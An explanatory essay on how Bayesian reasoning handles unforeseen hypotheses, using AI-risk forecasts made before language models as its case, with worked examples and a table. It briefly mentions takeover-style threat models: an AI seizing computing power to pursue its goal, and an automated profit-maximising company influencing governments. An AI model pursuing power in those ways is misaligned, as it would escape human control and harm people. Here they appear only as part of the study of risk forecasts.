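# Unforeseen Hypotheses in Bayesian Reasoning about AI Risk: The Case of Language Models

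## How language models became assistants, and what Bayesian updating needs

Bayesian reasoning is a way to revise beliefs using evidence. A person assigns a probability to each hypothesis they are considering, then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence likely. An unforeseen hypothesis is one they had not included, usually because it had not occurred to them. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for handling such hypotheses. These rules now bear on a dispute about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will do catastrophic harm, because most early writers on the subject did not imagine advanced AI arriving the way it did.

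The older picture was of a designed agent, a system that pursues a fixed goal, built in by its makers, as effectively as it can. Scott Alexander, summarising this literature on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI whose makers give it the goal of stopping global warming and then leave it to work on its own. The worry was that a capable machine of this kind would have reason to take whatever helped it reach its goal. Even a system built only to answer questions, one of the other designs that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered, might try to seize more computing power to answer them better.

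### From text prediction to agents

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document from the text before it. They do this over an enormous collection of books, articles, code and online conversations, and the result is a pretrained predictor.

Developers train networks to predict text mainly for the abilities the networks must acquire to do it, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains. To continue a worked answer to 347 × 28, a network needs something like the algorithm for long multiplication. To continue the record of a chess game, it needs the rules of chess. One of the paper's examples is a story in which David must decide whether to recommend a colleague for a job he secretly wants himself. Writing a plausible next sentence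 depends on some model of what David believes and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter piece for general readers, says that developers "grow" an assistant through training, whereas they program ordinary software.

A pretrained language model is awkward to use. Alexander told one to write a poem about trees, and it did it badly. He also describes a user who got a poor answer to a question, then got a better one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The model was only continuing the text it was given, and a clever answer was a more likely continuation of the second prompt.

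Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, narrowed this gap at OpenAI. They began from the observation that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their starting point was GPT-3, a pretrained predictor with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and they trained it further in three steps:

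1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

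The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, far less data than a pretraining corpus contains. Even so, the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred the newly trained model about 85% of the time. The models also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although the feedback data contained very few such prompts. A fairly small amount of human feedback had produced something like a general tendency to do as the user asks. But the models still made up facts and missed false premises, and the preferences they had learned were mostly those of the contractors and researchers.

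Developers later supplemented human ratings with written principles. After pretraining, Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with the aim of producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution, according to the models' June 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a release). Marks and colleagues interpret this whole stage as refining a single character, "the Assistant", out of the many that a pretrained predictor can imitate. They are unsure how complete that account is.

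The next stage uses reinforcement learning far more heavily, and much of the reward no longer depends on human preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how developers train what they call reasoning models. They first show the network a small number of good worked solutions. Then they let it attempt problems in mathematics, coding and logic, whose answers a program can check, and reward it for correct ones. The network learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers use much the same method to train models to take actions. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) covers systems that learn through reinforcement when to pause their reasoning and run a search, in some cases on the live web. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 this kind of work had become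 the main business of Scale AI, a data company that helps several large developers train their models.

The leading models of late 2026 are agents in the everyday sense. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released that November, the model can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems and coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are other AI agents that do parts of the job.

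Language models did not start out this way. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Alexander wrote that GPT "just genuinely isn't an agent" and that he did not expect this to change however good it got at predicting text. He may well be right about prediction alone, but developers also trained the same networks to carry out tasks. Anyone arguing about whether language models are reassuring needs to specify which stage of this development the argument relies on.

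### Priors, likelihoods and odds

Whether any of this should change a person's mind about AI risk is a question about evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard instrument for such questions. It takes two main inputs. The prior, P(H), is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that the evidence E would appear if H were true. The output is the posterior, P(H | E), the probability of H once the evidence is in:

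P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The term at the bottom, P(E), is the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis on the list, and it is often the hardest to supply. (How probable was ChatGPT, all things considered?) Comparing two hypotheses removes the need for it, since the same P(E) divides both sides and cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

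The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other did.

Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally probable, with prior odds of 1:1, and then observes something twice as probable under the first as under the second. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds are 2:1. If these are the only two possibilities, the first now has a probability of 67% and the second 33%. The result is the same whether the likelihoods were 80% and 40% or 0.8% and 0.4%, because only their ratio affects the posterior odds.

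Evidence that doubles the odds in this way amounts to one bit. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 8 is three bits. The unit is convenient because combining evidence then means adding bits instead of multiplying ratios. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, a belief starts at −30 bits, or odds of about one to a billion. Five bits of favourable evidence raise it to −25 bits, or about one to 34 million, which is still very improbable.

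The rule appeals to scientists partly because it isolates disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people with different priors can often agree on the likelihoods, either because the hypothesis logically implies the evidence or because they know how often such evidence occurs when the hypothesis is true. Most claims about the future of AI provide neither basis for agreement. The claim that superintelligent AI will by default have goals harmful to humans does not imply anything about whether chatbots will come first, and there are no past cases to count. So people who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree about the likelihoods as well as the priors.

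### Where the rule stalls

So far every hypothesis has been on the list from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as two steps, first setting the probability of each possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1. Neither step can add a hypothesis to the list. A hypothesis that nobody has formulated has no prior to scale up. If a hypothesis is on the list with a prior of zero, no amount of evidence can raise its probability, because zero times any number is zero.

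Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legal precautions against Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five test positive.

The likelihood ratio between her two hypotheses favours the careless kitchen by 20⁵, or 3.2 million to one, which is nearly 22 bits. Yet even a careless kitchen had only a 1 in 3,125 chance of producing five positives in a row. The inspector starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive whatever was in it. Contamination would make the five positives certain, so it predicts them 3,125 times better than the careless kitchen does. But she gave this hypothesis no prior, so Bayes'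 rule gives it no posterior. Wenmackers and Romeijn observe that leaving a theory out of the model in effect sets its probability to zero. The likelihood ratio between the two kitchens could not show that both had predicted the results badly, because it measures only how well they did relative to each other.

Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Philosophers dispute whether it can hold everywhere. For example, someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero probability to the coin being perfectly fair, and does not seem irrational. This difficulty does not arise for a short list of hypotheses about AI, so the rule is sound advice there. But it does not help with hypotheses missing from the list, because nobody can assign a probability to a particular possibility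 they have never thought of. The most they can do is reserve some probability for "none of the above".

There are, then, three ways to miss an event, and they have different consequences. Take a researcher writing about AI risk in 2010.

She may never have considered that companies would train a text predictor and turn it into an assistant. If so, this possibility lies outside her hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which she gives some probability, and her stated beliefs don't determine what she should think when it happens.

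Or she may have thought of it and given it a low probability, say 1%. Ordinary Bayesian updating can handle this case. Her odds start at 1:99, and a little under seven bits of evidence in its favour would bring them to even. Others can still criticise her judgement for starting so low.

Or she may have ruled the event out by giving it a probability of zero. If it then occurs, she can't apply Bayes' rule, because P(E) is the denominator and she would have to divide by zero. She has to change the prior itself, and Bayes' rule provides no way to do that.

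These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a researcher who never mentions text predictors may not have thought of them or may have considered them too unlikely to discuss. Whether she foresaw the event also depends on how specifically we describe it. In 2010 she might have given 40% to "advanced AI will come from machine learning", which includes the language-model path, without ever asking how probable that path was or what it would imply about danger.

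People who wrote about AI risk before language models generally held a worldview, a set of claims about how advanced AI would arise and how dangerous it would be. AI then developed in a way that many of them had considered little or not at all. Bayes' rule alone does not determine whether they should now think the danger is smaller, think it is about the same, or trust all detailed forecasts less, including their own.

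## Who had considered this path before it happened

Before ChatGPT, people had published versions of each idea that makes up the language-model path: that a system which predicts text well enough must acquire general abilities, that what it writes will then resemble what a person would write, and that developers can turn it into an assistant. It is less clear that anyone had combined these ideas, so the whole path may have been outside everyone's hypothesis space. If anyone had combined them, they may not have given the combination much probability.

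### Text prediction and the Turing test

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated English-looking text in "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" (1948). According to the IEEE Information Theory Society's *Claude Shannon*, he used Markov chains, which pick each letter or word according to how often it follows the ones just before it. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured how well people predict text. A subject who could see the preceding 100 letters of a passage guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. With no preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18 times in 100. Shannon estimated that, given long-range structure, each letter has only about one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. He also worked out some properties of an ideal predictor, a "machine or person" that always tries letters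 in order of their probability. He wanted to know how redundant English is, and did not suggest that such a predictor would be intelligent.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, did. In 1999 Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that answering the question "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the blank in "Roses are ___". Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, developed this into an argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Suppose the machine can compute P(s), the probability that a person would produce the string s, for every possible s. Then for any question q and answer a it can also compute

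P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine draws its replies from this distribution, it answers exactly as often in each way as a person would, and the judge has nothing to go on. Mahoney first assumed that the judge and the human contestant share one model of the language. Dropping this assumption helps the machine, he argued, because a judge who expects people to differ will forgive small discrepancies.

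Compression supplied a way to measure progress, because a model that predicts text better can compress it into a smaller file. The best possible code for a string of probability P is log₂(1/P) bits long, so a phrase takes ten bits if a model gives it a probability of 1/1,024, but only five if a better model gives it 1/32. In 2006 Mahoney started a benchmark for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter funded a related competition, the Hutter Prize.

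The idea that text prediction could lead to general ability and human-like conversation was in print more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Mahoney also took it seriously as a forecast. On a web page about his research, *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, he described the AI problem as apparently "close to being solved" and estimated that a solution would need 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text.

His version left out much of the engineering, though. He thought it was an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He argued against a larger dataset, partly because a program with a dataset on Google's scale could just count how often each phrase occurred, which he thought would be inefficient. He wrote that whether the benchmark would lead to AI "is not known", and he saw making a language model useful for a particular purpose as a separate problem.

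The rules of the competition also discouraged the method that later worked. An entry's score includes the size of the program that decompresses the file, and therefore the size of the model inside it. Gwern's *Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger that saved 0.01 bits per byte of text would break even only after compressing about 800 terabytes. Contestants had only one gigabyte to compress, so they had a strong reason to keep their networks small.

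### Why reinforcement learning looked likelier

The theory behind the prize was about agents. As Mahoney summarises it, Hutter proved in 2000 that an agent trying to maximise its reward in an unknown environment does best to guess that the environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with its observations. In this theory, prediction matters because it helps the agent choose rewarding actions. Someone who accepted the theory could easily conclude that powerful AI would be a reinforcement learner with a good predictor inside it.

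The experimental results of the 2010s encouraged the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning had produced AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, while networks trained to continue Shakespeare produced text that looked like a play but made very little sense. OpenAI, which later made the GPT models, also worked on reinforcement learning. Its best-known early projects included Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning research, and a team of agents that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Those agents beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

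Another argument was that a system that imitates people would probably stop at about their level, whereas one that learns from reward can keep improving as long as the reward distinguishes better from worse. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano relied on something like this in November 2016, when he proposed that researchers work on aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built from known machine-learning methods without new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of general AI arriving this way above 10%. But he thought developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to make a superhuman version, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. As an example, he described an automated company that maximises profit and outcompetes human firms by making cheaper goods and influencing governments.

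Christiano had therefore given an explicit probability to a category that includes the language-model path, though he expected a different member of it. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, similarly treated it as plausible that general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. Both views left room for the language-model path without singling it out, and so resemble the researcher who gives 40% to "machine learning" and never asks what share of that belongs to text predictors. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction of him on the podcast AXRP.

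### The parts of an assistant

The step from predictor to assistant also had precursors, the fullest in the work of Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent. He expected a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task.

Machine translation was one of Drexler's main examples. Developers trained translation systems on large, open-ended bodies of text, and Google's researchers had found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages ended up close together in the network's internal representations. He thought that such systems would benefit from knowing about history, molecular biology and mathematics, and that they could have this knowledge and still be safe as long as training kept them to their task.

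Drexler also proposed that AI systems learn from news, fiction, law, philosophy and other writing to predict which actions people approve of. Other systems could use these predictions to constrain their plans. People would define tasks and give feedback in ordinary language. He cited 2017 work in which Christiano and colleagues trained a system to predict a human observer's approval, then used its predictions to guide reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model uses the same idea.

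Most of what was needed to turn a text predictor into a general assistant was available by 2019, but Drexler proposed a different use for it. He argued that the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine well-focused ones, and that a general agent would offer "no compelling value" over a collection of services. His account does not include a single network that predicts every kind of text and that developers then train to help with almost anything.

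### Reactions to GPT-2

The possibility became easier to see in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a network trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text, around four times Mahoney's upper estimate. GPT-2 could do rudimentary translation, summarising and question answering, although OpenAI had not trained it for any of these tasks.

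In a short forum post, *Implications of GPT-2*, Gurkenglas (2019) suggested letting a future version of GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test while a human judge wrote the other. If it passed, people could use it to simulate a whole organisation of AI safety researchers working on the alignment problem. Gurkenglas called this a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", meaning systems that choose whatever actions score highest on a fixed goal, and added that it did not look like AI services either. The proposal combined general ability from prediction with human-like behaviour and a way to use the result. The proposal involved no further training, since the prompt alone was meant to produce the researchers.

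One reader doubted that GPT-2 could finish a sentence that asked for the list [3,1,2,2] in order. The reader then noticed that web text probably contains "2,3" more often than "3,2", which might help the model guess the answer, and switched to asking for the median of five numbers. Gurkenglas thought a sufficiently improved model could work out how to pass a Turing test if the prompt merely introduced the transcript of a successful one. In another forum thread, *Two small experiments on GPT-2*, a commenter imagined giving a superhuman language model the opening words of "a brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem" to continue, and remarked that this did not seem to fit the paradigm of most AI safety work.

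The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics who worked on language processing had reacted largely negatively, and that one of their complaints was that the model was "nothing special". They could have thought this about GPT-2 and still have expected much from its successors. But they knew what a language model was and had seen the new results, so if they gave this path little probability in 2019, it wasn't because they had never heard of text prediction.

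### Bostrom's four types and "Simulators"

Writers on AI risk had a ready-made classification into which they could try to fit the new systems. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes four types of advanced AI:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts in the world without further instructions, in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-term aims.
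- A tool does a job for its user, as ordinary software does, and does not pursue goals of its own.

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that GPT fits none of the established types of AI. The essay is about pretrained predictors such as GPT-3, and it discusses agents in general instead of Bostrom's category of sovereigns.

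In janus's sense, an agent comes from training that rewards a system for the outcomes of its actions. In pretraining, GPT's predictions have no effect on which text the network sees afterwards, so nothing in the process favours a network that manipulates its surroundings to make text easier to predict. GPT can write as a character who has goals and makes plans, but those goals belong to the character rather than the network. With a different prompt, it will write just as readily as that character's enemy, or let the character die because the plot requires it. Earlier work had tended to treat the trained system and the agent as the same thing. According to janus, nobody had argued for this assumption, which felt natural to people thinking about reinforcement learning.

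The oracle fits GPT poorly for another reason. A good predictor should make the mistakes most writers would make, whereas a good oracle gives true answers. A predictor may also respond to a question with three more, if the document would probably continue that way. GPT's output can become its next input, so a user can keep a story or an argument going for hundreds of pages, while an oracle stops once it has answered.

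janus granted that InstructGPT, the assistant that Ouyang and colleagues had made from GPT-3, behaves like a genie, but considered following instructions only one of the many patterns a text predictor can produce. As for tools, people used GPT to write code and draft essays, yet its makers had not optimised it for either job.

The essay proposed a fifth type, the simulator. The network relates to the characters it produces, which janus called "simulacra", as the laws of physics relate to the objects they govern. On this view, it is confused to ask whether GPT is honest or has goals without specifying whether the question is about the network or a character.

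Critics have objected to the claim that networks like GPT work by simulation, because predicting a document can be a different and much harder problem than re-enacting the process that produced it. For example, some documents give a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a piece of text and practically impossible to reverse, and print the original text after it. The writer had the text first and computed the code from it, but a predictor reading in order would have to work out the text from the code. This is a good objection, but it does not affect the claim that none of the existing types fit a pretrained predictor.

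But that claim holds for only one stage of development. A model trained to follow instructions is close to Bostrom's genie, and an agent that works for days on a loosely specified project has some of a sovereign's independence. Bostrom's list describes the finished products of 2026 fairly well, but it leaves out the model developers make first and how they turn it into the product.

The most useful evidence in "Simulators" about who had considered this path is janus's admission of having trained small networks to generate text one character at a time without ever asking what would happen if they kept getting better at it. janus calls this a "Huge mistake!" and changed their mind only after GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, who had popularised these networks in a 2015 tutorial, told janus that he hadn't asked the question either. The benefits promised in "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling",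 a 2016 paper by Google researchers, were fewer errors in speech recognition and better translations.

janus knew of no explicit discussion of the limit of text prediction before GPT, and of none earlier than Gurkenglas's post that took seriously the possibility that it might work. Mahoney's papers show that this is wrong about the literature. But they also show how little the idea had travelled, since someone absorbed in the subject could write a very long essay about it in 2022 without having come across them.

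### How much probability anyone gave it

Thousands of people have speculated about AI, so whatever had happened, a search would usually find a few who seem to have anticipated it. One commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog compared the best guesses made before 2017 with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, which has atomic bombs in it. A published precursor shows that somebody had thought of the possibility. To find out how likely they thought it was, we need a probability they stated at the time, or something they gave up for the idea, such as money or years of work.

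By that standard, Mahoney and Hutter gave real weight to text prediction, and Christiano gave it to the broad category of known methods. Later or hypothetical estimates deserve less trust. Christiano also suggested that a person in 1990, if forced to write down how general AI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20% on what he called prosaic AI. That may be true, but it is a guess about what someone could have believed, and it doesn't identify anyone who did. After language models had succeeded, Mahoney recalled that he had started his benchmark with the claim that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test. He had argued this in 2006, but in recalling it he left out his doubt about whether the benchmark would lead there.

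In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson describes having an idea but giving it little weight. In 2014 it occurred to him that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet could make it far better. He wondered why the experts weren't doing this, and "figured there was probably some good reason" that he didn't know. Bayes' rule works normally for someone who already gives a hypothesis some weight, and Aaronson says he "updated, hard" once he saw the evidence, some time during the pandemic.

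Replies to his post give examples of the other ways to miss an event. The machine-learning theorist Misha Belkin wrote that in 2010 the accepted theory of learning implied that such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". That is about as close as people come in practice to assigning a probability of zero. Someone who has assigned zero to an event that then happens has to question the reasoning behind it, and Belkin concluded that the field had overestimated its understanding of the theory. Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, had not foreseen the boom in 2010, in 2016 or even in 2019. He does not say whether he had never thought of the possibility or had dismissed it as too unlikely, and after so long he may not be able to tell. The same uncertainty applies to other recollections, including one from 2023 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the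 founders of the field of AI risk, described what he had missed.

By 1999, people had hypothesized that text prediction could produce human-like conversation, and by 2019 they had also considered training a system on a learned model of human approval. The premise that nobody had thought of the path is therefore too strong. Most people who knew of these ideas gave them little weight as a route to general AI, largely because reinforcement learning seemed more promising.

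None of these precursors contains the whole sequence from one very large predictor to a general assistant and then to an agent, and nobody in this group had worked out what it would imply about danger. Gurkenglas came closest, with one sentence about utility maximisers. A writer on AI risk in 2010 might have given some small probability to chatbots that learn from the internet, but still have had no likelihoods to put into Bayes' rule when those chatbots arrived.

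## Making room for a new hypothesis while keeping the old ratios

Suppose the researcher who wrote about AI risk in 2010 hears of the language-model path and adds it to her list of hypotheses. She must give it some probability, and because her probabilities must still sum to 1, she has to lower the probability of something else. Under the best-known proposals, she should change her other beliefs as little as possible, so her old hypotheses may all lose probability, but the ratios between them should stay the same.

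Philosophers call her predicament the problem of new theories. Clark Glymour raised it in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), together with a related puzzle about evidence that scientists had before they thought of a theory. As Aronowitz explains in *The Problem of New Theories*, Glymour anticipated the reply that an ideal Bayesian "would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", because she would have had every theory on her list from the start. He rejected this reply because Bayesians wanted to explain how scientists argue, and even the best scientific argument involves new theories.

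In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman considered confining Bayes' rule to the quiet periods between scientific revolutions. He objected that if every new theory that needs fresh probability counts as a revolution, revolutions happen with "monotonous frequency" and the rule hardly ever applies.

### The catch-all and its two difficulties

Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists divide their probability between the hypotheses people have seriously proposed and a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of these is true. A new hypothesis then takes its probability from the catch-all. Earman called this "shaving off".

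Aronowitz illustrates the idea with someone who finds pears in her fridge. She has considered only two possibilities, that her roommate went shopping and that no one did. Then she notices that the pears still have leaves and carry no stickers, and it occurs to her that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. If she had included "something else" among the possibilities, it would already have covered Nina's visit, and she would only need to divide it.

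Scientists often set a theory's prior by judging how simple it is, how much it covers and how well it fits with other theories. Shimony declined to give the catch-all, "something else", a probability, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him, because these comparisons need an actual theory. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, compares the catch-all to a container holding the names of all the theories nobody has conceived. We don't know how many names are in it, what they are, or what any of them stands for.

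The philosopher Patrick Maher thought people could have opinions about future theories. Someone might think the next theory in a field is unlikely to be simpler than the present ones, or might be willing to bet that it won't be. Romanovskiy answers that scientists judge simplicity from a theory's content, and that a person offered a bet on the seventh theory from now could reasonably reply that she has no idea. Romanovskiy allows that the history of science may justify a large catch-all for fundamental physics, but says it offers less guidance on narrower questions such as where syphilis came from. Some writers on AI try to estimate the size of the catch-all from the record of past forecasts.

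The other difficulty is estimating the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if none of the listed hypotheses is true. Occasionally this is easy. If the only listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the probability of a positive test under it is the test's false-positive rate. But in 2010, a catch-all about the future of AI covered the language-model path, computer emulations of human brains and many possibilities that nobody has described even now. The probability of ChatGPT's arrival would be different under each of them.

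One could give the catch-all the average of the listed hypotheses' likelihoods, an idea that the philosopher Michael Strevens mentioned and quickly dismissed. Romanovskiy objects that new theories often make very different predictions from old ones. People tend to look for a new hypothesis when the old ones fit the evidence badly, so the average would be most misleading when they needed it.

Leaving out the catch-all also has a drawback. Someone whose probabilities for the listed hypotheses sum to 1 seems committed to accepting a bet in which she loses everything she owns if they are all false and wins nothing if one is true. Strevens made an argument of this kind. Romanovskiy replies that the offer makes her think of the possibility that they are all false, and she can then add a catch-all and refuse. This reply works well for Romanovskiy's example of someone choosing a restaurant, but it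 is weaker for someone who publishes forecasts about technology decades ahead, because she should not need a bet to remind her that she may have missed something.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all and leave both of its numbers blank. They call their approach open-minded Bayesianism. In its fullest version it has four steps:

1. The catch-all gets a prior τ, which lies between 0 and 1 but has no stated value. The reasoner multiplies the ordinary prior of every listed hypothesis by 1 − τ, so that the total is still 1.
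2. She observes evidence E. The catch-all gives E an unstated probability x, so P(E) contains the unknown term τx, and she can't calculate the posterior of any single hypothesis. She can still calculate the odds between two listed hypotheses, because P(E) and 1 − τ both cancel.
3. Someone formulates a new hypothesis N. The catch-all splits into N and a smaller catch-all, so that τ = P(N) + τ′, where τ′ is the prior of what remains. The reasoner sets these priors retroactively, as if she were doing it before she saw E.
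4. She works out how probable N makes E and applies Bayes' rule. She can now calculate the odds of N against each old hypothesis, and the odds among the old hypotheses are the same as they were after step 2.

The food inspector can use this procedure to add the hypothesis that her test strips are contaminated. If she gives it the same prior as each of her two hypotheses about the kitchen, it becomes far more probable than either. The five positive results used to favour the careless kitchen but now count against it, even though she has not tested another dish.

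Wenmackers and Romeijn call this version "vocal", because the catch-all appears in every formula. In the "silent" version, the reasoner leaves the catch-all out and makes all her judgements conditional on the truth being somewhere on her current list. When she adds N, she gives it a posterior p directly and multiplies the posterior of every old hypothesis by 1 − p. This is simpler, but she can choose p without taking the old evidence into account. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which she uses the silent version most of the time and switches to the vocal version whenever her list changes.

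All three versions give only comparative results. N can be thousands of times as probable as its rivals and still be improbable, if most of the probability is in the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this as a consequence of admitting that the truth may not be on the list. Romanovskiy adds that methods without a catch-all do no better, because the definite numbers they produce also compare only the hypotheses someone has thought of. This limitation is more serious in debates about AI risk, where people usually want an overall probability of catastrophe. To give one, a forecaster must either assign numbers to the catch-all or say that the estimate assumes her list is complete.

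### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached a similar rule by studying choice. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a decision maker who becomes aware of possibilities she had not considered, and they infer her beliefs from her preferences. One of their assumptions is that her ranking of lotteries does not depend on which other acts she has in view. Their rule for awareness growth concerns any two old hypotheses a and b that had some probability:

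P⁺(a) / P⁺(b) = P(a) / P(b)

Here P is her probability before she becomes aware of the new possibility and P⁺ is her probability afterwards.

Reverse Bayesianism adds a possibility and scales the old ones down by a common factor. Its name comes from the symmetry with ordinary updating, which scales the surviving possibilities up by a common factor. If the old list had no catch-all and the new hypothesis N receives probability p, the probability of each old hypothesis a falls from P(a) to (1 − p) × P(a). If the list had a catch-all, Romanovskiy proves that the rule amounts to Earman's shaving off, provided that the old catch-all counts as the same proposition as "N or the new catch-all". The listed hypotheses then keep their probabilities as well as their ratios, and all of N's probability comes from the catch-all.

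The argument for the rule is that merely hearing of a third possibility seems to be no reason to change one's mind about how the first two compare. But sometimes thinking of the new hypothesis makes one old hypothesis look worse than another. Even where the rule holds, it does not determine p. Karni and Vierø (2016) later give the decision maker beliefs about how likely she is to discover something she can't yet imagine, and these beliefs partly serve as a catch-all.

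### An example with numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster considers two hypotheses about advanced AI. Hypothesis A is that it will be a designed agent that pursues a fixed goal. Hypothesis B is that it will be a collection of narrow services, as Drexler expected. She gives each a probability of 0.45 and keeps 0.10 in a catch-all. Then she thinks of N, the language-model path, and moves 0.04 from the catch-all to N, leaving 0.06 in the catch-all.

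Her evidence is that the leading AI systems are assistants made from text predictors. She judges that this had a probability of 0.02 under both A and B, and 0.5 under N. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.009 for both A and B, and 0.020 for N. To get posteriors, she must divide each product by the total for all the hypotheses, including the remaining catch-all, so she also needs the probability of the evidence under the catch-all. The last two columns of the table use different assumptions about that probability.

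| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0 | Posterior if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: designed agent | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| B: narrow services | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| N: language-model path | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Remaining catch-all | 0.06 | 0 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |

A and B both lose about half their probability, but the ratio between them stays at 1. Adding N didn't change that ratio, and neither did the evidence, because it was equally improbable under A and B. If the evidence had been twice as probable under A as under B, Bayes' rule would have moved the ratio to 2, with or without N.

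This example helps to answer two complaints Earman had about shaving off. He worried that later theories would get priors too small to give them much chance. In the example, N starts with only 4% but overtakes both rivals, because the evidence is 25 times as probable under N. Earman also pointed out that a revolutionary theory can take a great deal of probability from its rivals, as Einstein's special relativity did from the theories of Lorentz and Abraham, whereas shaving off leaves the rivals untouched. In the example, shaving off leaves A and B at 0.45, but they fall once she applies the evidence.

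A likelihood of 0 for the remaining catch-all is a poor assumption if she takes it literally, because it reduces the catch-all's probability to 0 and leaves no room for the next surprise. But the figures in that column can also be read as the probabilities of A, B and N given that one of the three is true, as in the silent version, and then the catch-all's likelihood doesn't affect them. In the last column, the catch-all's probability rises from 0.06 to 0.14. If the evidence were as probable under the catch-all as under N, the catch-all would rise to 0.44 and N would reach only 0.29. So a surprising event can be evidence for hypotheses that nobody has formulated yet, as well as for the new one.

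To see what this does to her estimate of the danger, suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% under A and 10% under B. Before she thought of N, her overall risk was 30%, leaving the catch-all aside. Using the first set of posteriors, A and B now contribute only 14 percentage points between them. The rest is 0.53 times the risk under N:

- If the risk under N is 5%, her overall risk falls to 17%.
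- If it is 30%, her overall risk does not change.
- If it is 80%, her overall risk rises to 56%.
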